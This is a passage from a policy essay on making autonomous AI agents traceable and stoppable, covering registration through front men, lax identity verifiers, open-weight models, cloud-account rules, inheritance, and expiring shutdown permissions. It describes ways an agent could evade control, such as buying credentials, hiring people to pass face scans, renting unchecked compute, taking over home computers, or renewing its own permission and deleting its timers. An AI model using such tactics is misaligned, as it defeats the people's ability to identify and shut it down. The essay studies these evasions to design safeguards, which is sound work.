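A person who wants to hide can pay somebody else to register. Hu and Fangting imagine an agent doing the same. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires gig workers to pass face scans for it, and names an empty online collective as its owner. Its paperwork is perfect, but officials can never meet the owner. The scenario is fictional, but people already sell verified accounts to human fraudsters.

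A front man is still more useful to investigators than nobody. The police can question him, and the threat of prosecution would make such people harder to recruit. But he may not know how to stop the agent. A useful law would therefore require the registered person to have a working way to shut the agent down and to test it regularly. Otherwise, the law might produce a complete list of people who can't stop the agents registered to them. This rule would prohibit sealing an agent in a trusted execution environment unless somebody kept the power to shut it down.

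Identity verifiers may also have an incentive to be careless, because their customers pay them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from buying it. A government would have to inspect verifiers and be ready to close any that were not checking identities.

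### Open-weight models

Nobody can force a person who downloads an open-weight model to attach an identifier to it. Chan and colleagues left this problem largely unsolved in 2024. They suggested a free automated service that would issue IDs to people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. That would help honest users avoid being locked out, but somebody launching a fraudulent agent would not apply for an ID.

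A tracing rule can still work if it applies to the businesses the agent needs instead of to the software. The US cloud company in the example would have to know who opened the account, whichever model ran on the machine. If the creator had given a real name, investigators could look for that person or their heirs. Without a real name, the company would have refused the account. The agent could then have rented all eight chips from private owners in the decentralized market, most of whom would not check who was renting.

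An agent on a home computer would escape this kind of rule because it needs no host. The internet provider knows who pays for the connection, so officials could visit that person, but that person may be a victim whose computer the agent has taken over.

### When the responsible person dies or dissolves

Even an accurate register will gradually become outdated as people die and companies close. Hu and Fangting drafted a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, to deal with this. It would require every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not, verified humans vote on a new steward, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a community-governed commons.

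Hu and Fangting then look for ways to attack their own scheme. Thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take over the agents. Someone could hide a real death and keep collecting the earnings. Worst of all, a contract that transfers valuable property when someone dies gives the heir a motive for murder. Hu and Fangting propose more witnesses, waiting periods and a way for the supposedly dead owner to object, but each fix adds another institution that someone can deceive.

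Much of this trouble comes from trying to keep the agent running. If the agent stopped by default when its owner was reported dead, a false report would interrupt the agent instead of letting someone steal it, and nobody would gain an agent by killing its owner. An heir who wanted the agent could restart it from a saved copy after proving the right to it, as with any other inherited property.

The law could build this in by requiring the responsible person to arrange for the agent's shutdown before launching it. The simplest way is a permission that expires unless the person renews it. If renewal is due every seven days, the agent keeps running for at most seven days after its owner dies, and for three and a half on average. By comparison, the example agent could run for 30 days on its reserve alone. Renewal has to require the person's presence, such as a face scan or a physical key, because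 an agent that holds its owner's passwords could otherwise renew its own permission. The host should check for renewal, since an agent could remove a timer from its own code.

A sudden stop may hurt people who depend on the agent, for example if it orders medicines for a small pharmacy. The permission could instead expire in stages, so that the agent first loses the power to take on new work, copy itself or move money to new addresses, and then finishes its existing tasks before it stops. The owner could also name a successor in advance who agrees to take over. US law already imposes similar duties on older industries, requiring the largest banks to plan for their own orderly failure and coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. Regulators let some coal companies back that guarantee with only their own finances, and several of those companies went bankrupt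 in 2015 and 2016. Someone other than the owner should therefore hold any deposit for cleaning up after an agent.

Companies are easier to deal with than people because they usually can't be dissolved without an official's involvement. In England, a dissolved company's property passes to the Crown, which may decline to keep it. The Crown would therefore legally own any agent the company left behind, without knowing about the agent or holding its keys. Before removing a company from the register, officials could require its directors to certify that they have shut down its agents or transferred them to somebody who accepts responsibility. Directors who certified falsely would remain personally liable.
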